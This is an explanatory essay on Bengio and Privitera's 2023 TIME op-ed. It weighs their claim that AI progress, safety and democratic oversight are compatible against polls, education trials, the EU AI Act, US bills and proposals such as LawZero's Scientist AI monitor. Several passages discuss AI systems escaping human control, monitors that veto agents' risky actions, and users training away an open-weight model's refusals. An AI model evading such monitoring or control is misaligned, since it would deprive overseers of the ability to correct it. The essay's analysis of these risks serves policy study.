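# Bengio and Privitera's 2023 TIME op-ed on AI progress, safety and democracy

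## The op-ed and its case that progress, safety and democratic participation are compatible

In autumn 2023, TIME published a short opinion piece by Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, "How We Can Have AI Progress Without Sacrificing Safety or Democracy". They argued that societies do not have to choose between better artificial intelligence, protection from its dangers and a public say in its development. Their Beneficial AI Roadmap proposed four policy goals intended to serve all three aims.

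Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind systems such as ChatGPT. In Time's 2023 profile *Yoshua Bengio*, he described a situation that "looks desperate for humanity" and a plan to move his research towards technical safety. Privitera founded and directs the KIRA Center, an independent Berlin non-profit that works on AI policy, according to Founders Pledge's *Daniel Privitera*.

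The op-ed ran in TIME100 Voices, a section for essays by people on the magazine's lists of the influential. TIME opened the section on 18 September 2023, according to Axios' *Time doubles down on Opinion content* (2023). The Future of Life Institute included the op-ed in the reading list of its monthly newsletter, *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety*, sent the week of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The op-ed was therefore published between the section's launch and the newsletter, most likely in October. Just before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI and the G7 countries released a voluntary code of conduct for developers.

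A general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-4, can do many kinds of task, and other firms build products on it. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter; Bengio and Privitera use the looser term "open-source". Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it.

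### The argument and the trilemma

Bengio and Privitera begin with three values: progress, which would bring the benefits of AI; safety, which would protect against misuse and loss of control; and participation, which would let the public, not just a few companies, help decide how AI is built and used. Pursuing any one of these alone has drawbacks. Bengio and Privitera say public debate treats the three as mutually exclusive, so that anyone who supports one seems to oppose the others. They regard this as false polarization, in which people believe they disagree more than they do, and which can become real if left unaddressed. Because most people hold all three values, they argue, policy should pursue all three. They think four goals would achieve this: investing in uses of existing AI, funding research on trustworthy AI, democratizing oversight, and monitoring and evaluating AI progress.

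Bengio and Privitera claim that people agree more than they think and that some policies serve progress, safety and democratic participation at once. Either claim could be true without the other, and the two need different evidence.

The same three values had appeared together earlier that year. Around the start of February 2023, Siddarth, Huang and Wang launched the Collective Intelligence Project, an incubator for new ways of governing technology, with a white paper on what they called the transformative technology trilemma. They defined progress as "advancing technological capabilities", participation as "enabling public input and self-determination", and safety as "avoiding disproportionate risks". They wrote that rival camps assume gains in one require significant losses in another, and that this assumption leads to three kinds of failure.

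Capitalist acceleration gives up safety for progress. Markets drive development, and the public takes part only as consumers and investors. The founders grant that this decentralizes decisions and funds advances such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. It also lets a start-up use CRISPR to edit pathogens with little public oversight. Authoritarian technocracy gives up participation for safety. A few trusted bodies control the dangerous technology, on the view that the public is too slow or too hard to coordinate. The founders' example is China's zero-Covid policy, which imposed strict monitoring, drew protests and was abruptly reversed. Under shared stagnation, people protect local control and equality by holding technology back, and go without investment in areas such as nuclear power, public health and new medicines.

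"Trilemma" is a slightly misleading word here. The best-known trilemma in economics is a result showing that a country cannot have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent monetary policy all at once. Siddarth and her co-founders instead describe an assumption that people make, and they look for a "fourth path" around it through better methods of collective decision-making, such as citizens' assemblies and online deliberation. They accept that some trade-offs may have to be made, but write that people should make them in light of material outcomes and good information about preferences, not from "preconceived assumptions". This position is more guarded than TIME's headline, since it leaves open how often a trade-off will turn out to be real.

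### Do people disagree less than they think?

Psychologists and political scientists have studied false polarization for decades, mostly among American partisans. For *The Perception Gap* (2019), the non-profit More in Common surveyed about 2,100 American adults after the 2018 midterm elections. It asked Democrats and Republicans what they thought about contested issues and what they believed the other side thought. On average, each side estimated that about 55 percent of its opponents held extreme views, when about 30 percent did.

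Some experimental evidence suggests that a mistaken belief in polarization can produce actual polarization. In *Self-Fulfilling Misperceptions of Public Polarization* (2014), Douglas Ahler first found that a representative sample of Californians thought both liberals and conservatives were more extreme than they actually were. In a second study, conducted online, he told a randomly chosen group of participants where liberals and conservatives stood on average. Those participants then gave opinions 8 to 13 percent more moderate than the rest. People seem to adjust their views to where they think others stand, so overestimating polarization makes their own views more extreme. The effect is modest but consistent with Bengio and Privitera's argument.

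It is less clear whether any of this carries over to AI. Ahler could compare perceived positions with measured ones because liberals and conservatives are large groups that pollsters can sample. The camps in the AI debate of 2023 were mostly researchers, executives and campaigners, and many of them did disagree about the facts and about policy. Later TIME100 Voices articles, as listed by Time (2026), include both real disagreement and agreement between camps. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, wrote against California's AI safety bill of 2024, while the actors Mark Ruffalo and Joseph Gordon-Levitt wrote that the governor was wrong to veto it. They disagreed about the bill itself, and clearing up a misunderstanding would not have changed that. But Dean Ball, a policy writer wary of heavy regulation, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who fears loss of control,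 signed a joint article with four transparency proposals that both could accept, even though their larger disagreement remained.

The case is stronger for the general public. When the op-ed appeared, the campaign group Control AI had just published a YouGov poll. According to the Future of Life Institute, it found that a "decisive majority" of British voters supported government regulation of AI. The institute's *'Imagine A World' is out today!* had carried a similar headline about polls about two months before the summit. Both results warrant some caution because advocates promoted them.

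In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, asked American adults to choose between safety rules and faster AI development. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. On participation, the Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 55 percent of American adults, and 57 percent of the AI experts it surveyed, wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. *Who Will Side With the People Over the 'Architects of AI'?*, a December 2025 opinion piece in Common Dreams, put the share of Americans wary of unchecked AI at 53 percent and argued that no major party represented them.

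These polls are evidence against the picture of a public split into hostile camps, but they give less support to the idea that nobody has to choose. Gallup asked respondents to choose between speed and safety, and four in five chose safety at the expense of speed. They agreed on which matters more, but a politician who took the poll as a mandate would slow AI down, sacrificing some progress. Pew asked about control over AI in one's own life, such as whether one can refuse an automated decision. A person can want that without wanting to sit in an assembly on the training of frontier models.

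### From shared values to compatible policies

Even if everyone values progress, safety and democratic participation, there may be no policy that satisfies all three. Nearly everyone wants low taxes, good public services and little public debt, but that agreement doesn't help a government balance its budget.

The claim that progress, safety and democratic participation are compatible can mean two things. The modest version is that some available policy would do at least as well as the present one on all three and better on at least one. The ambitious version is that a single available policy would do best on all three. The modest version can easily be true where a society has neglected cheap and useful measures, and a government that has spent little on safety research probably has some. But once a society has adopted enough of these measures, it can no longer improve one of the three without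 worsening another.

The four goals fit the modest claim, and so does Bengio and Privitera's concession that a pause in AI development may become necessary. If a pause could ever be the right policy, then in some circumstances safety has to come before the next model, and the ambitious claim is false. Read as making the modest claim, the op-ed is much more defensible than its headline, but it is also a weaker answer to someone who thinks those circumstances already exist.

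Disagreement about facts is a further difficulty. Two people may agree on how much progress and safety matter and still disagree about a licensing rule (one that lets only approved developers train or release certain models), because one puts the chance of loss of control at one in ten and the other at one in ten thousand. People also disagree about how much such rules would hold back progress. At a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be to winning the race for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied (Undark, 2025). Cruz's question assumed a trade-off, and Altman's company had an obvious interest in the answer. Still, if prior approval would make a country lose its lead, a roadmap that includes licensing gives up some progress. Better information about the size of this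 effect could narrow the dispute.

Others close to the debate disagreed on the same point in the month of the op-ed. The Future of Life Institute reported that its president, Max Tegmark, told a Senate forum on 24 October that innovation and safety could coexist, though only with government regulation and oversight. On the same day, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, was promoting a paper on why humanity should choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI. The two men presumably shared the institute's values, but their positions are compatible only if "innovation" excludes such AI.

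### What counts as progress

Much of the op-ed depends on an ambiguity in the term "AI progress," which can mean either that models become more capable or that more people make good use of existing AI. For example, hospitals might adopt tools that read scans, schools might get tutoring software, and small firms might automate their paperwork.

If progress means wider use of AI, it is fairly easy to show that it is compatible with safety and democratic participation. A government can pay for useful applications while restricting the training of new frontier models, since the applications run on existing models. Even a pause in training would do little to slow this kind of progress. The public can also participate, because a hospital or a town can decide what it wants to use such a tool for. The op-ed's first goal, to invest in uses of existing AI, fits this meaning of progress.

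If progress instead means more capable models, a pause stops it by definition, and a licence slows it whenever the regulator takes time or refuses. The white paper also uses progress in this sense, to mean the advance of "technological capabilities". Offering wider use of today's AI as the answer to the trilemma therefore changes the meaning of one of its three terms. Wider use would not satisfy people who hope that a much stronger model will cure diseases that present tools cannot.

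Siddarth and her co-founders suggest a way between the two readings. In their launch post, they called the trilemma a useful companion to differential technological development, the idea that a society should speed up technologies that lower risk relative to those that raise it. On that view, the debate should be about which technologies to speed up, rather than how fast "AI" as a whole should advance. For example, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins is a new capability, but it brings nobody much closer to losing control of a general-purpose system. Such selective progress can coexist with tight limits at the frontier. How much of the promised benefit it would deliver is an open question, and the answer affects how much society would give up by imposing those limits.

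Whether a safety rule helps progress also depends on the time horizon. If a rule delays a model by a year, people lose a year of its benefits. But if it also prevents a disaster that would have destroyed public trust, or worse, then over twenty years it has helped progress. Much of the appeal of the compatibility thesis comes from this longer view. The view is reasonable, but it means that a patient who needs the drug this year bears a loss for the sake of later patients.

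### A hard case: a model that can help design a virus

Bengio and Privitera acknowledge a conflict over open models. Open release can spread dangerous abilities, but keeping models closed concentrates power in the companies that own them. For example, if a company published the weights of a model that can give substantial help in designing a dangerous virus, it could make that help widely available, but withholding the weights would leave the company in control of the model.

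Progress is a strong reason to release the model. Vaccine researchers anywhere could adapt it to their own work without paying the company or asking its permission, and other developers could build on it. The company could preserve some of this benefit by giving access only to vetted laboratories, but the ones it turned away would tend to be small and poor.

Safety is a strong reason not to release a model's weights. A user who holds the weights can train away the model's refusals, and the company cannot recall released copies. Bengio argued in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that cutting the number of people with access a thousandfold would lower the risk by almost as much. If each of *N* people independently causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to *Np* while *Np* is small. If *p* were one in ten million, an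 invented figure, the chance would be about 9.5 percent with a million users and about 0.01 percent with a thousand, roughly 950 times lower. The calculation assumes that the thousand are no more dangerous than the average user, and vetting should make them less so. But a small group with sole use of a powerful system may be tempted to abuse it in other ways, which the formula leaves out.

Democratic participation supports both sides of the debate over releasing model weights. Anyone can study and change an open-weight model, which gives people a share in how AI is built and used. But the company alone decided to release it, and that decision exposes billions of people to a risk nobody consulted them about. Keeping the weights private also has a drawback for democracy. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio (2023) warned that AI could concentrate power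 in a few hands, contrary to the principle on which democracy rests.

Defenders of open models reject the assumption that openness and safety are opposed. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting about openness and safety that Columbia University convened. Its co-authors include Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project and people from Mozilla, Hugging Face, Meta and Mistral. They hold that openness can improve safety because outsiders can examine a model for faults, many groups can build protections for it, and people from different cultures can take part in its oversight. Sayash Kapoor, one of these co-authors, had argued with Rishi Bommasani and colleagues in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what a person could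 already do with a search engine, a textbook or a closed model. They found that nobody had yet measured this risk well for most kinds of misuse.

The argument from scrutiny is strong for ordinary faults, such as bias or a tendency to invent facts, but much weaker for the virus. When outsiders find a hole in open software, its users install the repair because they want the protection, whereas a person who wants the virus will keep the old version. The point about marginal risk is better, since it requires evidence before anyone restricts a model, and in 2023 the evidence was thin. But it only bears on whether a given model is dangerous. The model in the example is dangerous by assumption, and the defenders have no obvious way to make the open release of such a model safe.

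Bengio and Privitera propose limiting who can hold the weights of a dangerous model while giving more people a say, through public bodies, in what its owners may do with it. In effect, this separates the use of a model from authority over it, which open release combines. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, a collection of expert forecasts, made a similar proposal for escaping both autocratic centralization and ungovernable decentralization. That contributor thought that spending even a tenth of the resources now going into AI advances on reinventing democratic systems, together with safety work and international agreements, could reduce the likelihood of a "truly dystopian 2040" to as low as 10 percent. The figure is a guess, but it gives some idea of the scale of institution-building involved.

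This is probably the best available policy for the virus model, though hobbyists and small laboratories without a licence are worse off than under open release. The policy also depends on timing, because a company can close access in an afternoon, while a public body with the staff, legal powers and legitimacy to supervise that company takes years to set up. Until then, the restriction concentrates power with nothing to balance it.

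## Public money for useful applications and safety research

The roadmap's first two goals, on uses of existing AI and research on trustworthy AI, mainly require spending, so they are easier to reconcile with progress than a limit on open models is. Bengio and Privitera also want the law to shift much of the safety work from small firms to the companies that make the underlying models.

### Who does the safety work

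A five-person firm that builds a homework helper on another company's general-purpose model cannot afford to test that model for dangerous abilities. The company that trained the model knows it and can test it once for everyone. If a thousand small firms each had to run the same tests, they would all pay for the same work and get worse results, and some would stay out of the market.

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the makers of general-purpose models and the firms that build on them. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, as it stood in July 2026, a model's maker must document its training and testing, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The maker must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this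 information includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and the origin of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The maker of such a model must also test it against deliberate attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft.

The five-person firm remains responsible for what its own product does. If the product marks exams or decides who gets into a school, for example, the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems apply. But the firm takes on a model maker's duties only if it modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24, which is far more than a small firm will use and some 33 times the amount the Commission uses as a rough indicator that a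 model is general-purpose.

The arrangement helps least with open models. The maker of a free, open-source model below the systemic-risk threshold need not prepare the documents for downstream firms, although it must publish the weights and basic information about architecture and use. A firm with little money has good reason to choose such a model, but must then do much of the testing itself. Makers of closed models may also withhold trade secrets. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, and makers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to know whether small firms have less to do as a result.

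### AI tutors

A market may undervalue a product when the people who need it most cannot pay, or when much of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. Both are true of education, and the op-ed gives AI tutors as an example of a use that deserves public money. In 2023 the benefits of AI tutors were still mostly hoped for. Results from several randomized trials came out in 2026, and they differ widely. The trials measure effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' scores spread.

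The most encouraging school result comes from Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. Researchers randomly assigned half the classrooms to use an AI tutor in half their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, and students worked in pairs at a shared device. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th, but the uncertainty is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, though it hired an outside firm to write and run the exams. The other classrooms had ordinary lessons, so the trial also cannot separate the tutor's effect from that of the devices and the work in pairs.

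Stronger students gained more. The estimated benefit grew by 0.195 SD for each additional SD of initial mathematical skill, so a student who started one SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. If a government buys such tutors to help students who are behind, it may widen the gap between them and stronger students.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed remedial mathematics classes in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some grades, chosen at random, practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available. Achievement rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD) over a school year, about what earlier research would predict from the same practice without AI. The median student messaged the tutor in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The programme was still good value at about $15 per student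 a year. If human tutoring costs $3,000 and raises scores by 0.3 SD, in line with the figures Oreopoulos and Low cite, each tenth of an SD costs $1,000, against roughly $20 to $25 for the software. But that value seems to come from the practice problems, which long predate generative AI.

Access to an AI tutor lowered students' grades in a randomized trial at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors, 15 of whom were randomly assigned to add the tutor to their courses. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor among sections of the same course, and 0.29 lower across all courses, though the evidence for the second estimate was weaker. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been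 to university. About 74 percent of requests to the tutor sought information, explanations or solutions, while 11 percent concerned practice or test preparation. According to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, the university had planned to offer the tutor to all 40,000 of its students, and its provost asked for the trial first.

A month later, a larger university trial found the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design their own AI aids, such as practice tutors and role-playing exercises. Across 7,200 students, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD, with a range of 0.06 to 0.59. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design. They may be right, but the contrast with Maryland is less clear than they suggest, because instructors there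 also chose the tutor's course materials and could set it to coach students instead of instructing them directly. The trials also measured different outcomes. Maryland's final grades can reflect coursework, and recorded participation, which includes handing in assignments, fell by 0.90 SD in the sections with the tutor, so some of the lost marks may be for work that students never submitted.

The trials are evidence against a ministry buying access to AI and leaving students to use it on their own. Teachers planned the use of AI in both of the trials that found large gains, and a ministry could pay for teachers' time and for a randomized test before any wide release.

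### Public deliberation with AI

Bengio and Privitera's other test case concerns democracy. The op-ed links to a 2023 paper by Small, Vendrov and colleagues on Polis, an online consultation platform, to show how AI could help large numbers of people deliberate. Users write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on those of others. They cannot reply to each other, which gives them little opportunity to quarrel. Software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that every group tends to support.

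Polis essentially scores a statement by multiplying the rates at which the groups agree with it, so a majority cannot make a statement rank highest just by being larger. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. If 95 percent of the large group and 10 percent of the small group support a statement, it has 86.5 percent support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.10. A statement with 70 percent support in each group has less support overall but ranks higher, with a score of 0.49.

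Small and colleagues tested Anthropic's model Claude on the laborious parts of such a consultation, including moderation and summaries. They found the summaries especially promising, although in 2023 the model could not take in enough text at once to summarize a large discussion well. These pilots showed that a model could do some of the work, but did not establish whether citizens would reach better decisions.

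Later experiments have tested that more directly. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system that reads a group's opinions, drafts a common statement and revises it after criticism. The system beat human mediators at finding common ground and left groups less divided. But *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), which Google DeepMind published in June, found no significant improvement when AI models facilitated live discussions. Its 879 participants, in groups of three, divided a total of $7,200 in real donations among charities. Three people can probably manage without a facilitator, so this result is weak evidence about consultations with thousands of participants, where somebody has to condense what everyone wrote.

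At that scale, summaries may leave out some people's views. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) praises programmes such as Engaged California, which first asked residents how to rebuild after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, for mapping thousands of contributions while keeping minority positions visible. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that summaries by language models often underrepresent such positions. The Habermas Machine instead gave minorities too much weight after processing their criticisms. Public bodies can check for both errors by publishing the original contributions and votes beside the summary. Winning over people who distrust AI may be harder, since a survey experiment found that respondents were less willing to join a deliberation that involved AI.

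### A climate panel for AI

Bengio and Privitera modeled their proposal for safety research on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A similar body would map the risks of AI, researchers would draw up an agenda for each risk, and governments would fund the work on solutions. Within weeks, the summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a report similar to the proposed mapping of risks. In November 2023, Bengio became chair of what is now the International AI Safety Report. According to TIME, the original group had 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 nations, the EU and the UN. Privitera was lead writer of the first full edition, published in January 2025. For the second, he advised Bengio during planning and then was a consultant.

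That second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Like the 2025 edition, it summarizes what researchers know about the abilities of general-purpose AI, its risks and the available safeguards, and does not recommend policies. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition leaves these wider concerns to a new UN scientific panel and concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier.

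Governments approve the IPCC's climate summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to disown the findings later. The AI report's writers instead have full discretion over the text, and the government nominees give only technical feedback. This lets the report keep up with a field that changes every few months, but it binds nobody. The United States withheld its support in 2026 and is not on the published list of countries that nominated panel members. Most of the leading developers are American, so its absence matters for any government action on the findings. The science probably suffered less, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the report.

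The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives laboratories more guidance on what to work on next than a map of the risks does. More than 100 researchers and officials, including Bengio, met in Singapore in April 2025 and started from the first International AI Safety Report. They sorted the open problems into assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of systems after release, for example by monitoring them and being able to shut them down. They also pointed out that rival companies and countries can share some of this work without giving away an advantage.

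The op-ed called for an agenda for each risk, but the Consensus is organized by lines of defence. A funder worried about engineered viruses therefore has to look for relevant research in all three parts. However, one method, such as a reliable test for hidden abilities, often applies to several risks, so this structure probably avoids some duplicated work.

Progress has been weakest on funding. In October 2023 Bengio and other scientists asked companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Companies do not report such spending in a form that outsiders can add up, but the publicly known sums differ greatly. The Alignment Project, an international research fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute, opened in 2025 with about £15 million. LawZero, Bengio's own safety laboratory, started with $30 million, according to Fortune. Bengio,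 Clare and colleagues put developers' announced data-centre investments at hundreds of billions of dollars. LawZero's starting sum is 0.03 percent of even $100 billion. The comparison is rough, because it leaves out the companies' internal safety research and because data centres also serve customers, but no plausible correction would bring the share near a third.

### Laboratories for defensive AI

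Bengio wanted some of the public money to fund more than ordinary research. His *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* asked whether humanity needed a "plan B" in case regulation failed. A criminal group or a careless company might still build a dangerous system, and people might then need an AI at least as capable to defend themselves. In the *Journal of Democracy*, he proposed that a group of democracies set up several non-profit laboratories to develop such defences. Governments would provide most of the money, and a multilateral body would set the rules and pool computing power. The laboratories would share results with one another but keep many of them secret from outsiders, so that attackers could not design around the defences. Safe discoveries with other uses, such as in medicine, would go to universities and industry.

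He argued that investors would press a company to put market share before safety. A single government might use the technology against its rivals or its own citizens, and even a democracy can collapse. Having several independent laboratories at a similar level would avoid a single point of failure, because if one failed, the others could respond.

Suppose each laboratory in the network has a 1 percent chance of losing control of its system, an invented figure, and that the failures are independent. With five laboratories, the chance that all fail is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9 percent, almost five times the risk with a single laboratory. The network is safer only if the remaining systems can contain the one that escapes. They might be able to stop a computer virus, but outnumbering the escaped system may not help against an engineered pathogen,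 which spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine. The failures also would not be fully independent, since laboratories that share their methods can share a flaw.

Such laboratories could also intensify the race they are meant to guard against. To outmatch a rogue AI, they would have to work at or beyond the frontier, and a thief or defector could use a defensive system to attack. Bengio saw the danger of an arms race, and his rules would forbid the laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance, but outsiders could not easily verify that they complied. To the Chinese government, a secret programme run by a group of democracies with their security services would look much like a weapons programme, whatever its charter said. His plan to share safety methods with all countries would ease the suspicion a little. Inspections would ease it more, but they are hard to combine with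 secrecy.

### LawZero and the Scientist AI

No government has built this network. The nearest thing to it is LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025 and that Canada and Germany have since funded. Its main project is "Scientist AI", a model that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. According to Fortune (2026), the core model would only make honest predictions about how the world works, and developers could build more capable systems on top of it. Scientist AI is meant to guard against dangerous AI, aid reliable research and serve as a step towards safe systems at or above human level (TIME, 2025).

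As a safeguard, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm before each step taken by an AI agent (a system that acts on its own, for example by sending emails or running code). If the estimate exceeded a set threshold, the software would block the step. The more steps agents take, the lower the threshold has to be. With a limit of one in a million, agents that take ten million steps a day, each with a risk just under the limit, would still cause about ten serious harms daily. The estimates must also be reliable for events that have never happened, which have no track record to check against.

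The idea grew out of the 2023 essay, in which Bengio had already observed that an AI unable to act autonomously is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. In other respects LawZero departs from his design. It is one laboratory, so it does not remove the single point of failure, and it received private backing before public money. It has its own board instead of a multilateral governing body, and Fortune describes that board as a guard against the technology becoming a tool of domination. In 2023 Bengio imagined defensive systems that would outmatch rogue AIs, whereas the Scientist AI would run alongside a company's agents and veto their dangerous actions. This gives rival states less to fear, but it protects only companies that choose to install it, and a criminal group with an open-weight model would leave it out.

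## Public oversight, tracking of AI chips, licensing and outside testing

A company can leave out LawZero's safeguard unless somebody has the authority to require it. The roadmap's third goal, democratizing oversight, concerns who should hold that authority. The fourth, monitoring and evaluating AI progress, would give overseers the information they need to use that authority.

### Access to AI and authority over it

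When companies speak of democratizing AI, they usually mean letting more people use it. Bengio and Privitera distinguish this from democratizing oversight, which gives the public a say in what companies may build and release. Even if everyone had a free chatbot, a few executives could still decide what the next one can do.

In *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, Siddarth divides democratization into use, development, benefits and governance. Democratizing use means giving more people access to AI and the education to benefit from it. Democratizing development means that the people an AI system affects help to design it. Democratizing benefits means spreading the gains from AI, for instance through shared computing power or company charters that distribute windfall profits. Democratizing governance means deciding collectively on the direction of AI, including how much safety to trade for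 innovation.

The op-ed uses "oversight" for what Siddarth calls governance, and the spending it proposes on useful applications partly covers use and development. None of its four goals deals with who receives the profits, which is a gap because a very profitable company can lobby the regulators who are supposed to oversee it.

### Whether elected governments are enough

Bengio and Privitera rely mainly on governments for oversight. Elected governments can fine companies, and voters can remove those governments. But hardly anyone chooses a candidate for their position on frontier models, and people in other countries bear the same risks without having a vote.

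Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. They begin by noting that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace in September 2026 but could not simply slow down. They compare the situation to a "stag hunt", a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare caught alone, but one who doubts the others will leave to take the hare.

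As an invented example, suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to a company, racing ahead is worth 1, and slowing down while any rival races is worth nothing. The company does better by slowing down only if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will hold back is above one in four. If it has five rivals who decide independently, it must believe that each has at least about a 76 percent chance of holding back. Landemore and Tang therefore want verification, plus a witness whom every side trusts. They argue that evaluators whom the companies bring in, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government.

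The argument depends on the game being a stag hunt, in which each government prefers to hold back if the others do. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting military dominance may prefer the lead even if everybody else holds back, and then assurances about the others won't help. Citizens chosen by lot also can't tell from a visit whether a laboratory is cheating. They would depend on the same technical evaluators, although they might make the evaluators' findings more credible.

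A more modest role for citizens' assemblies seems easier to defend. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Both tasks call for judgements about values, and neither has to be done quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* criticizes the focus on random selection and deliberation, and argues for studying the enduring publics that shape collective behaviour instead. An assembly disbands after a few weekends, so if a company then lobbies against its recommendations, a union, party or campaign group has to defend them.

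### The laws the roadmap counted on

In 2023 Bengio and Privitera could cite the EU's draft AI Act, a Canadian bill and several American drafts, and they wanted binding minimum rules worldwide. The EU Act came into force in August 2024, and the Commission can now enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

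Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act never passed. It died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session.

In the United States, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system in September 2023, but Congress did not enact it. President Biden's executive order of that October required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. States then acted ahead of Congress. California's SB 53 of 2025 lets the largest developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, report that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They see it as a way to produce evidence for later laws, which is useful but does not give public bodies the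 power to stop a model.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in December 2026 that would add that power. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. By contrast, the first version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte as sponsor, was meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte is not formally on the revised bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

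Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes further in most respects. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use, and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds civil penalties and emergency powers. It is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any bill still needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

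Binding global rules on AI remain a long way off. The Council of Europe opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit training. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Axios reported that the United States had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after an earlier summit in September. Neither government has accepted a limit that the other could verify.

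### How chips could show what they have trained

Any such limit would need a way to verify compliance. Bengio and Privitera link to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which sets out how a government could check the training runs of companies, or of another government, without learning their secrets.

A large model has too many weights to fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds and updates a piece of the model. Under Shavit's scheme, software built into the chip pauses it at random moments and copies that piece into the owner's storage. The software also keeps a hash, a short fingerprint of the copy that does not disclose the weights. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew it could swap in harmless weights beforehand. One copy per chip every ten days, on average, is enough for his calculations.

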